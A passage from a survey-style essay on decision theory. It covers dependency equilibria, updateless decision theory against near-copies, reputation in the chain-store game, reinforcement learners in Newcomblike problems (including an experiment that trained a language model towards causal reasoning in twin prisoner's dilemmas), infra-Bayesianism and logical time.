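So Spohn lets the utilities change, as he did in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that in round one the agent expects the two players' moves in round ten to match with probability 0.9. It then expects 2.7 points from cooperating in round ten and 1.4 from defecting. When round ten comes, the agent regards the other player's move as independent of its own, and defecting looks better by 1 to 2 points. To restore cooperating's earlier 1.3-point advantage, the agent would have to value cooperating 2.3 to 3.3 points more than before.

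Even if an agent could do this, it would need a reason to expect the correlation. Spohn has the players start out believing in a strong correlation, which their cooperation then confirms. But two players who start out expecting independent moves would see no trap and no reason to change their utilities, and would defect ten times. Mutual cooperation also doesn't always confirm the right sort of correlation. In the two-round game, the other player's next move was almost independent of the agent's after both had cooperated.

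Spohn withdrew the argument in 2003. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, he wrote that he no longer saw "how it can be reasonably worked out", and that the single game needed rethinking instead. He proposed the dependency equilibrium, which allows the players' choices to be correlated, whereas a Nash equilibrium treats them as independent. Every move that a player might make must have at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative, with each move's expected payoff calculated from the probabilities of the other player's choices conditional on that move.

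With the payoffs used here, two players are in a dependency equilibrium if each cooperates half the time and their moves match with probability exactly 5/7. Cooperating and defecting are then each worth about 2.14. The cooperative and uncooperative pairs are not in a dependency equilibrium, because they sometimes defect even though cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff. Mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, as long as a player that defected would expect the other to cooperate at most half the time.

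Spohn gives this a causal explanation, although it looks like EDT. *Dependency Equilibria* suggests that the two players' decision situations have a common cause, which entangles them. The players can maintain the entanglement and cooperate, or break it and defect. Neither has to believe that its move causes the other's. A sceptical causal theorist will ask why a player shouldn't break the entanglement at the last moment, when the other can no longer react. To answer this, Spohn needs the temptation to break it to be part of what the players share, and he only sketches how that would work.

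The idea also applies to ten rounds if we treat each player's whole policy as a single move. Spohn proves that any pair of moves is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. Constant defection is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player 10 points. Constant cooperation gives each of them 30, so it qualifies, as do many other courses of play. The result resembles the folk theorem, but it relies on correlation between the players' choices rather than on patience. In both cases, the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

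### Near-copies and two versions of UDT

For UDT, the difficulty is to say what depends on the agent's policy. The formula E[U | π] has two readings, and Kollin, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that they give different advice as soon as two players are not exact copies. FDT is functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT to which the same argument applies. The two versions are:

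Conditional: choose the π that maximises E[U | my procedure returns π]

Counterfactual: choose the π that maximises E[U | do(my procedure returns π)]

The second version uses logical counterfactuals. It works out what would be true if the procedure returned π, holding fixed everything that doesn't depend on the procedure's output. Both versions cooperate with an exact copy, because the copy's move depends on that output.

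Kollin points out that real agents could only approximate UDT, using random sampling and shortcuts, and would have different amounts of computing power. Two different approximations are different procedures, and neither depends on the other even if both derive from the same ideal theory. An agent using the counterfactual version therefore treats the other player's move as fixed and defects. An agent using the conditional version treats its own output as evidence of what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore of what the other player will do, so it cooperates if the two approximations are similar enough.

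With the payoffs from the two-round game, the two versions can give very different values for the same move. Suppose an agent thinks ideal UDT is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that each player independently follows the ideal recommendation with probability 0.9. In a single round, the conditional version gives cooperating an expected payoff of 2.46 and defecting 1.72. Under the counterfactual version, the other player has a 0.5 probability of cooperating whatever the agent does, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.5 and defecting 3.

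If the ideal recommendation is the same in both rounds, an ordinary EDT agent would defect after mutual cooperation, because it would then be almost certain what the recommendation was. The conditional version of UDT keeps to its original plan and cooperates again. Updatelessness therefore matters against a near-copy but not against an exact copy, where EDT cooperates to the end anyway.

The counterfactual version could still cooperate if both players were likely enough to be running exactly the same procedure. With these payoffs, the minimum probability is 3/7 if other opponents cooperate half the time, and it ranges from 1/3 to 1/2 depending on how often they cooperate. Kollin thinks the real probability is far lower, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and any difference breaks the link between the players' choices.

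This may be too pessimistic for a game as simple as the prisoner's dilemma. Kollin considers that both players might solve easy problems exactly and approximate only on hard ones, which would restore the link, but thinks this too would be fragile. One reader objected that a model of what depends on a decision is a practical tool, and that an agent may build the model in whatever way predicts other players well. An agent could then treat two slightly different programs as the same procedure. That would restore cooperation, but it requires a rule for how much difference to ignore, which the counterfactual version lacks.

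The conditional version cooperates with a near-copy because it counts correlations that don't run through its own output. For the same reason, it would cooperate twice in the original two-round game, where the players merely had similar tendencies. Anyone who thinks a smoker with a lesion should go on smoking will find this hard to accept. Kollin is less persuaded by the lesion case, and in any case claims only that the conditional version is better for someone who wants UDT to cooperate reliably with similar opponents.

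In a repeated game, agents that use the counterfactual version have another way to cooperate, because a near-copy can react to their past moves. If the discount factor δ is high enough, two such agents can sustain cooperation with grim trigger, as CDT agents can. If the game is known to last ten rounds and how both agents reason is common knowledge, they defect in every round, while near-copies that use the conditional version can still cooperate in the last round.

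## Threats against a series of rivals

When two near-copies keep each other cooperating with grim trigger, each one's threat works because they will meet again. Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, published in 1978, has one player threatening opponents who each move only once. A chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns, and in each town one possible rival decides whether to open a shop of its own. The rivals decide in turn, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the store either shares the market or fights, for instance by cutting its prices until both lose money. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, lists Selten's payoffs for each town:

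| | Store | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Rival enters and the store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

The store wants the highest total. It gets 100 if nobody enters, and 40 if everyone enters and it always shares.

A store that reasons by backward induction gets 40. It has no later rivals to deter in the twentieth town, so it shares there, and therefore in every earlier town too. Each rival foresees this and enters. CDT and EDT stores both reason this way, because the rival has already entered by the time they choose. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1981) points out that even a rival that had watched the store fight everyone before it would still expect the store to share.

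Selten called this a paradox because it seems more sensible to fight early on. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines a store that fights the first seven rivals and so keeps out the next nine. Those nine towns bring in 45, more than the 40 the store would earn by sharing in all 20 towns, and sharing with the last four rivals would raise the total to 53. Compared with sharing, a fight costs the store 2 and each rival it keeps out is worth an extra 3, so fighting pays if it deters more than two rivals for every three fights.

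The game in a single town has two Nash equilibria. In one, the rival enters and the store shares the market. In the other, the rival stays out because the store would fight entry, and the store loses nothing by threatening this because it never has to carry out the threat. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, set the second equilibrium aside because the store would have no reason to fight once the rival had entered.

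### How a small doubt deters rivals

Kreps and Wilson restore deterrence by making the rivals slightly unsure of the store's preferences. With a small probability, the store is tough, meaning it prefers fighting to sharing. Otherwise it is an ordinary store with Selten's payoffs.

An ordinary store shares in the last town, so the last rival stays out only if the store is more likely than not to be tough. Suppose the second-to-last rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the store is tough. If ordinary stores always shared with this rival, a fight would prove that the store was tough and keep the last rival out, so an ordinary store would want to fight. But if ordinary stores always fought, the probability of toughness would still be 30% after a fight, and the last rival would enter. In equilibrium, an ordinary store fights just often enough that a fight raises the probability of toughness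 to one half. The total probability of a fight is then 60%, which is enough to keep the second-to-last rival out.

A rival stays out if the probability that the store is tough is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of rivals remaining, including itself. Each extra rival therefore halves the probability required. With a 10% probability, the first 17 rivals stay out, and an ordinary store expects 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. With a probability of only 0.1%, the first 11 stay out and the store expects 73.

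Those early rivals stay out without ever seeing a fight, because they can predict what would happen if they entered. Fighting would reduce the store's payoff by 2 but preserve its reputation, while sharing would reveal that the store was ordinary and lead all the later rivals to enter. Because sharing would cause those later entries, a CDT store takes the resulting loss into account.

Milgrom and Roberts get much the same result when rivals instead think the store may simply follow a rule, such as always fighting. They also mention possible real cases, including the "fighting ships" that shipping lines once used against new competitors, though they say it is hard to know whether the aim was to deter others. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, doubt about what other players know can be enough to produce this result.

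Rosenthal tries to explain deterrence without hidden types. In his approach, each player treats the game as a one-player decision problem and assigns probabilities to everyone else's moves, much as in AlephNeil's version of UDT. If the last rival thinks the store might fight, perhaps by mistake, Rosenthal expects this small chance to compound from town to town until most rivals stay out. But this seems to require rivals to treat earlier fights as evidence. If rivals base their probabilities only on future payoffs, as players do in his worked example, a fight doesn't change them, because future payoffs are the same whether the store fought or shared.

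Deterrence does not require doubt if the number of rivals is indefinite. Suppose another rival follows with probability δ, and rivals stay out unless the store has shared before. Fighting costs the store 2 now and preserves an extra 3 in every later town, so fighting is worthwhile when 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4. There are many other equilibria. In one, rivals expect the store to share whatever it has done before, so they always enter and the store has no reason to fight them.

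### What a patient player can secure

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, show that a small doubt rules out the equilibria that are bad for the long-run player. They consider a long-run player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all the earlier play. Their result uses the Stackelberg payoff, the most the long-run player could get by publicly committing to one action. Manea, in *Reputation*, defines it as follows, where a is the long-run player's action, b is a best reply to a, and u is the long-run player's payoff:

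Stackelberg payoff = max over a of (min over b of u(a, b))

The minimum matters only when the opponent has several best replies. Committing to fight gives the store 5 and committing to share gives it 2, so its Stackelberg payoff is 5.

Fudenberg and Levine assume a positive probability, however small, that the long-run player always takes its Stackelberg action. The player's average payoff in every Nash equilibrium is then above a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1.

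In the chain store game, a rival enters only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most one half. If the store then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it always fights. If that probability starts at 0.1%, this can happen at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take it above 1. An ordinary store can therefore imitate one that always fights and never have to fight more than nine rivals. Against twenty rivals, at least eleven stay out, which guarantees the store a payoff of at least 11 × 5 = 55.

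With an indefinite series, the worst case is that all nine fights come at the start. If each successive town is discounted by a factor of δ, the store's average payoff is then 5δ⁹. This is about 4.57 at δ = 0.99 but only 1.94 at δ = 0.9, less than the store would get by always sharing, so the guarantee is useful only to a patient store.

The theorem is about games in which both sides move at once, and Fudenberg and Levine note that it needs modifying when they don't. If a rival stays out, nobody learns whether the store would have fought. This doesn't hurt the store, which gets its 5 anyway. It would be a serious problem for a new restaurant whose customers stay away until they trust its cooking, since they can't learn that the food is good without eating there.

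### An updateless store

Now suppose there is one town, one rival and no history, but the rival can read the store's policy. If the policy is to fight, the rival stays out and the store gets 5; if it is to share, the rival enters and the store gets 2. A UDT store therefore adopts the policy of fighting and gets its Stackelberg payoff in a single round. In effect, it does the calculation in Manea's definition, finding the rival's best reply to each policy and choosing the policy that gives the store the most. Kreps and Wilson set this equilibrium aside.

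A store that uses CDT or EDT gets 2, because it would share the market once the rival had entered, and the rival can see this and so enters. Against twenty rivals that can read the store's policy, a CDT or EDT store gets 40 in total, and a UDT store gets 100.

The threat can work even if rivals sometimes misread the store's policy. Fighting is a better policy than sharing if it reduces the probability of entry by more than 40%. If rivals read the policy correctly with probability p and act on what they read, p must be above 62.5%. But a sensible rival would also consider what it believed beforehand. If it initially gave probability f to a policy of fighting, it should stay out after a reading of "fight" only if f is above 1 − p. When readings are 90% accurate, a rival that initially gave fighting a probability below 10% would assume the reading was wrong and enter. Unless its policy is perfectly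 readable, an updateless store therefore also needs rivals to suspect beforehand that it will fight.

If the rival can't read the policy, a UDT store facing a single rival shares and gets 2. Its policy can't affect whether the rival enters, so with a policy of fighting it would just lose that 2 whenever the rival entered. Trockel shows that choosing early doesn't solve this problem. In his version of the game, the store picks its response before the rival moves, but the rival doesn't see the choice. He argues that this is a fair way to model Selten's story, because the choice makes no difference unless the rival enters. Deterrence is then a credible equilibrium even in one town, since a rival that expects a fight will stay out and the store loses nothing by having chosen to fight. But nothing in the single game gives the rival a reason to expect a fight. Trockel accepts that deterrence is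 no more plausible there than before, and relies on a series of actual fights to make it convincing.

Against twenty rivals that see only its past actions, a UDT store needs a reputation as much as any other store does. If the rivals have a 10% doubt, the store's expected payoff is 91, and it shares the market in the last town, as a CDT store would. Against rivals that can read its policy, it would fight even in the last town.

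| Rivals | CDT or EDT store | UDT store |
|---|---|---|
| One, sees no policy or history | 2 | 2 |
| One, reads the policy | 2 | 5 |
| Twenty, see the record and know the store is ordinary | 40 | 40 |
| Twenty, see the record and have a 10% doubt | 91 | 91 |
| Twenty, read the policy | 40 | 100 |

Being readable therefore helps a UDT store but harms a CDT store that relies on its reputation. If rivals with a 10% doubt could read the store's policy, a UDT store's total would rise from 91 to 100. A CDT store's total would fall to 40, because its reputation depended on rivals being unsure what it would do.

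Reputation and updateless choice can both secure all or nearly all of the payoff of a credible commitment. Reputation requires rivals who can observe past play and enough future business to make up for the losses from a fight. An updateless commitment requires neither, but the rivals must be able to recognize it.

A subsidy for entering affects a readable policy and a reputation differently. Suppose each rival gets an extra half point if it enters. Entering and being fought is then worth 0.5, which is still less than the 1 for staying out, so a perfectly readable policy of fighting still deters everyone. But a rival that must judge the store by its reputation now stays out only if the probability of a fight is above 75%. In Kreps and Wilson's model with a 10% doubt, the number of rivals deterred falls from 17 to 12, and the store's expected total falls to 76. Li and Pei (2021) find that a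 small subsidy makes a store that is building a reputation fight more aggressively, while a large one removes its incentive to fight. A subsidy above 1 would also defeat the readable policy, because rivals would rather enter and be fought than stay out.

### Rivals that enter regardless

Some rivals may enter regardless of the store's policy. Each time the store fights one of them, it gets nothing instead of the 2 it would get by sharing. If all twenty rivals are like this and the store always fights, it gets nothing in total instead of 40.

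A UDT store's prior determines how much of this risk it should take. Suppose each rival independently has probability s of being stubborn, and otherwise reads the policy perfectly. The store can't tell which kind it is facing. Always fighting has an expected value of 5(1 − s) per town, so it is better than sharing when s is below 60%. If s is 25%, the store expects 75 in total from always fighting. It fights each stubborn rival, even in the last town, where the fight can't deter anyone else. A store protecting its reputation also loses money on such fights, but only while enough later rivals are watching to make up for it.

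The best policy is different if the rivals are all of one kind. The store can then plan to fight the first rival that enters and share with any that enter later. If all the rivals read its policy, none wants to be the first to enter, so the store gets 100. If they are all stubborn, it gets 0 in the first town and 2 in each of the others, for a total of 38. This plan is better than always sharing if the probability that the rivals read its policy is above 1/31, or about 3%. When the first rival enters, the store learns that all of them are stubborn and that fighting will gain it nothing, but it still fights once. This sacrifice is similar to paying Omega after tails.

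If the store could recognise stubborn rivals, it would do better to share with them and fight only the others. With five stubborn rivals out of twenty, it would get 85 instead of 75. But a rival that made itself stubborn would then get 2 instead of 1, so the other rivals would have a reason to do the same.

A similar conflict can arise over reputations. Kreps and Wilson consider a single rival that has all twenty chances to enter. If only the rival is unsure about its opponent, the result is the same as with twenty separate rivals. But if the store also suspects that the rival might gain from entering even when it is fought, the rival has a reputation to protect too. An ordinary store and an ordinary rival may then both lose money in a price war, each hoping the other will give in first.

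## Learning from repeated play

A chain store that knows how its rivals respond can work out its best policy before it faces a rival in the first town, but an agent that doesn't know the rules needs many rounds to discover them from its own results.

### A simple learner meets Newcomb's predictor

Take a learner that knows only that it can take one box or both. It keeps an estimate of what each choice pays, starting at zero. In most rounds it makes the choice with the higher estimate, but in one round in ten it picks at random. After each round, it updates the estimate for the choice it made:

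new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The predictor foresees each choice with 99% accuracy, including the random ones.

Suppose the learner takes both boxes first. The predictor has left the closed box empty, so the learner gets $1,000 and its estimate for two-boxing rises to $100. Its estimate for one-boxing is still zero, so it takes both boxes again, and the estimate for two-boxing rises to $190, then $271, and towards $1,000. Eventually a random pick makes it take one box. The predictor foresaw this too, so the learner gets $1,000,000 and its estimate for one-boxing rises to $100,000. From then on it takes one box except when a random pick says otherwise. The predictor's rare mistakes disturb the estimates for a while, but in the long run the estimates hover around $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

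Those are the values an EDT agent calculates from the rules. The learner reaches the same values by averaging its rewards, without any notion of a predictor. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argues that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the repeated problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports early experiments consistent with her claim, in which standard learners chose the act with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

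The same learner does badly against the record-based predictor, which causal, evidential and updateless agents all handled easily. That predictor fills the box according to the previous choice, so the current choice affects the current reward only by adding $1,000 if the learner takes both boxes. A learner that credits each choice only with the reward from the same round tends to end up taking both boxes. To do better, it has to remember its last choice and give some weight to the next round's reward.

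### A predictor that knows only the odds

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners of this kind in problems where the rewards depend directly on the learner's policy. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner will take one box, but can't predict the outcome of a random choice. The open box always holds 5, and the closed box holds 10 with probability p.

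Taking one box therefore gives an average reward of 10p, and taking both gives 10p + 5. Two-boxing looks better at every value of p, so the learner does it more often, which lowers p and both estimates. The learner ends up with 5 a round. Its average reward is 5 + 5p, so it would have earned 10 a round by always taking one box.

Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every act it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a learner's reward estimates become accurate and it comes to favour the acts with the highest estimates, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. Here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that explores too little can get stuck on one-boxing, to its own benefit, because it never discovers that taking both would yield 5 more.

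This result is compatible with Kosoy's claim. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one for a learner. They think their version is more realistic for computer programs, which can choose pseudo-randomly while others know the odds from the source code. Their example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Careful driving does well in this trial because other drivers don't know the day's style. Once they learn that the car is always careful, they may start cutting in front of it, which the trial couldn't show.

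A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the course of events change smoothly with the policy, but the learner may never reach it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent goes to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who knows the agent's odds of choosing each city, chooses with the same odds. The agent scores 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that mostly picks the city with the higher estimated score can't do this. While it favours Aleppo, Death usually goes there too, so Damascus looks safer, and the reverse happens after the learner switches.

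Learners that choose more evenly when their estimates are close can sometimes settle on a mixture. In simulations of a variant where dying in Aleppo still scores 5, such learners reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three options and prove that these learners almost never settle in it. Based on simulations, they conjecture that the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner, when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10.

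### Rewards that the learner credits to the wrong thing

The simple learner also fails in counterfactual mugging, but for a different reason. Suppose Omega tosses a new coin each round and knows the probability p that the learner would pay on tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives the learner $10,000 with probability p.

The learner makes a choice only on tails. Paying always brings −$100 and refusing always brings $0, so its estimates settle at those values and it stops paying. The $10,000 rewards arrive on heads, when it makes no choice, so its estimates don't link them to paying. A learner that begins by paying half the time averages $2,475 a round at first. After it has learned to refuse, it still pays on 5% of tails because it sometimes picks at random, and its average falls to $247.50.

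Counting later rewards doesn't help. Omega responds to the policy, so later rounds look equally good after a payment and after a refusal, and counting them adds the same amount to both estimates. Counting them would help if Omega checked whether the agent paid last time, because paying would then change later rewards.

Another remedy is to assign values to whole policies. A learner could pay for a thousand rounds, refuse for a thousand, and compare the average payoffs per round, about $4,950 and $0. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that value policies directly converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. This remedy requires a new coin toss each round, because in Demski's series with a single toss, an agent that got tails could experiment forever and never see a reward.

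XOR blackmail misleads the simple learner in the opposite direction. In the version in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't.

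An owner who always pays gets the letter whenever there are no termites and loses $10,990 a round on average, while an owner who always refuses gets it only when there are termites and loses $10,000. But a learner that compares its results after receiving letters finds that it loses $1,000 when it pays and $1,000,000 when it refuses. It therefore learns to pay, as EDT recommends, even though paying doesn't affect whether there are termites.

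### A language model trained against its copies

Repeated play between copies raises the same problem of assigning credit. Bell and colleagues observe that when an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the policy is ratifiable if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is therefore to defect.

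*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training a large language model, Kimi K2.6, on such games. Each of 32 prompts described a single game and told the model that the other player was another instance of itself with the same weights. In one, two stallholders each chose whether to hold a price or slash it. Others had less of a story, such as one where each player named a warm or a cool colour. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, and mutual defection earned nothing. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point and the defector gained 2, or 10 in some prompts.

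At each of 70 training steps, the experimenters sampled 16 answers per prompt, graded each answer by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced it by the difference between its grade and the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect at the lower payoffs, each cooperator faces seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07, while each defector faces eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens the reasoning that led to defection, even though 16 cooperators would have earned 1 each.

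In a sample answer to the stallholders' game from the first step, Kimi wavered at length and then cooperated, because an identical model would reach the same conclusion. By step 70 it defected, on the ground that slashing the price was better whatever the other did. Its stated views moved as well:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the correct decision theory, 1,000 samples | 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training |
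| Benchmark of 130 questions on attitudes | 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT, 2 the other way |
| "Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma?" | "Yes" rose from 0 to 18 times out of 20 |

The new view depended on the wording of the question. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi never answered yes in 20 attempts, before or after training. They say they designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe and can't estimate its size in ordinary training. Companies are unlikely to train models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the pressure towards CDT in more general settings may be weaker and noisier. Further training might also easily reverse the effect.

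### Whether the two sides vary together

Kimi moved towards causal reasoning, whereas a simple learner in Newcomb's problem moves towards one-boxing. One explanation is that a learner attributes the other side's response to its own act only if the two vary together within a round. When the predictor foresees the act, the box is full in 99% of rounds where the learner one-boxes and 1% of rounds where it two-boxes. In Kimi's groups, a cooperator was no more likely than a defector to meet a cooperator, because the 16 answers were drawn independently.

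Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem supports this explanation. It keeps the boxes and the prediction but removes the variation within a round, and the learner then takes both boxes. So the difference between a predictor and a copy can't explain the result.

The explanation also implies that Kimi would have learned to cooperate if its copies' answers had been correlated strongly enough. Suppose a fraction c of pairs share the same random numbers, and therefore give the same answer, while the rest answer independently. At the lower payoffs, cooperating then beats defecting by 2c − 1 points, however common cooperation is, so training would favour cooperation when c is above one half. In the prompts with a reward of 10, this threshold would rise towards 0.9 as cooperation became more common.

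The phrase "within a round" is too narrow for learners that count later rewards, since they can credit an act with a later response. At the lower payoffs, the copies in Kimi's training also varied together from one step to the next, because the average score fell as the model cooperated less. The grading did not reflect this fall, since a group of sixteen cooperators scores 1 each and a group of sixteen defectors scores 0 each, but in both groups every answer equals the group's average and so gets no reinforcement.

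The experiment's result therefore depends a good deal on how the grades were calculated. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) argues that when an overseer scores an agent by the expected utility of its acts, two decision theories affect what the agent does: its own and the one the overseer uses to compute the score. Kimi's grades were calculated with the other answers held fixed, much as in CDT. If each answer had been paired with an exact copy of itself, cooperating answers would have scored 1 and defecting answers 0.

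### Learning with the worst case in mind

Kosoy's approach to these problems, infra-Bayesianism, starts from a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning, whose usual guarantees assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained that an agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. A world that contains a simulation of the agent is too big as well.

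An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of a daily bit, 0 or 1, where a hypothesis covers the even-numbered days and is silent about the odd ones. Formally, the hypothesis is a set M of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by the worst of them:

choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over every μ in M, of E[U | π, μ]

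To represent a predictor, *Belief functions and decision theory* sets up one possible environment for each policy that the predictor might have foreseen. If the agent ever acts against the foreseen policy, the environment gives it an infinite reward. Since the agent judges policies by their worst case, it can ignore any environment in which it has a chance of that reward. In counterfactual mugging this leaves:

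| Agent's policy | Omega foresaw paying | Omega foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | infinite | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | infinite | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays, as a UDT agent would. The infinite reward is only a technical device, and *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces it with a rule that removes the probability of any branch that contradicts the prediction. Under this rule, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, pays in counterfactual mugging and refuses XOR blackmail.

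### What pseudocausality rules out

Kosoy said on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. The written results are more limited because they require a condition called pseudocausality. A problem satisfies this condition if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy that agrees with π* in every situation it can lead to is also optimal.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor fails this test. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would take both never sees a full box, so it never faces the situation in which it would choose wrongly. The worst-case calculation therefore goes wrong. Suppose an agent plans to take only that box if it is full and both if it is empty, but the predictor has wrongly predicted that it would always take both. The box is empty, so the agent takes both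 for $1,000 and never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. Its worst case is no better than that of an agent that would always take both, so, unlike a UDT agent, it has no reason to prefer the better policy.

A small error rate combined with repetition fixes this. Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the box 1% of the time for an agent it expects to take both. In a single round, the version that removes contradictory branches still gives the agent no reason to leave the $1,000. Over many rounds, a full box is increasingly likely to expose a wrong prediction. The probability that this has not happened is 37% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. With enough rounds, the agent therefore prefers to take only the full box whenever it sees one.

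*Belief functions and decision theory* also requires that choices in the distant future have little effect on the present. This allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It rules out a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will take one box forever, because taking both boxes even once, a million rounds from now, would empty the box today. The proof that an optimal policy exists relies on this requirement.

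*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* proves that, for pseudocausal problems, policies that are optimal for the infra-Bayesian model become optimal for the original problem as the agent gives more and more weight to later rounds. The theorem is about optimal policies, so to get a result about learning, one must also assume that the agent includes the right model among its hypotheses and does nearly as well in the long run as the best policy for that model. Kosoy says that variants of the theory have weaker conditions but concedes that some may be contrived.

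Working programs are only beginning to appear. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first proof-of-concept implementation, for problems in which each round is independent of the others. In Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 in the closed one, its agent takes only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the threshold given by Lewis's formula. But the program already contains the payoffs and the accuracy, so, in the paper's words, "there is nothing to be learned". The result confirms that the decision rule works but leaves open whether an agent could learn the payoffs and the accuracy by playing.

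The infra-Bayesian agent does learn in another test, but its caution lowers its score when most worlds are safe. It chooses between two options that pay 1 point with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the better option also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian learner that had expected only 1% to be risky suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, a Bayesian learner with accurate expectations fell short of the best policy by a median of 0.4 points, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

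### Whether learning can tell causes from predictions

Kosoy concludes more broadly from the repeated Newcomb problem that EDT and CDT each assume a model of the world without addressing whether an agent could learn it. The model is a probability distribution for EDT and a network of causes for CDT. A learner that infers causes from its choices and rewards will conclude that taking one box causes the closed box to be full. If it then applies CDT to the network it has learned, it takes one box. Kosoy responds to the objection that such learners just follow EDT by asking which learner would then count as following CDT. Standard methods of causal inference need interventions from outside the system, and an agent's choices aren't such interventions if a predictor foresees them.

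The comparison with EDT is a good one, because the simple learner's estimates are averages conditional on its act and on whatever it has observed. If it can see into the closed box, it keeps separate estimates for full and empty boxes, finds that taking both pays $1,000 more in either case, and takes both. EDT also recommends taking both boxes when they are transparent.

A causal theorist can reply that the learner has mistaken a correlation for a causal effect. The predictor seals the box before the agent chooses, and an agent that knows this has good reason to deny that its choice affects the contents, however strong the correlation. The agent may also be able to test this by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee and letting it decide the choice. The box will then be full equally often on heads and tails, and taking both boxes will pay $1,000 more. Bell and colleagues' learner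 in effect runs this experiment, and it ends up taking both boxes.

When the predictor foresees every coin flip, the agent can't use coin flips to test whether its choice affects what is in the box, so the causal theorist has to rely on what the agent has learned elsewhere about time and sealed boxes. Kosoy's argument is therefore strongest for a learner whose only experience is of the game. An agent that knows when the predictor sealed the box can tell causation from correlation, but it still has to decide whether a correlation without a cause is a reason to leave the $1,000.

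## A single game analysed as a repeated one

A learner needs many rounds to discover how its opponent responds. An agent that plays only once can instead imagine how the game would go, and some authors argue that this gives it something close to the experience of earlier rounds. If they are right, two players might cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma for the same reasons as in a repeated one.

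### Logical time

Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) orders events in "logical time", by what depends on what rather than by when they happen. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the next few moves in her head, sees that she would lose and leaves the bishop where it is. Her actual game depends on how the imagined one came out, so the actual game is later in logical time. Someone who predicts another person's choice is trying to be later than that choice in the same sense. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that game theory already works somewhat like this, since it calls two choices simultaneous when neither player knows the other's, even if they choose at different times.

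According to Demski, an agent predicts its opponent's move by looking at similar problems that are simple enough to work through, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. These simpler problems serve as earlier rounds, so an agent could play tit for tat in a game that happens only once.

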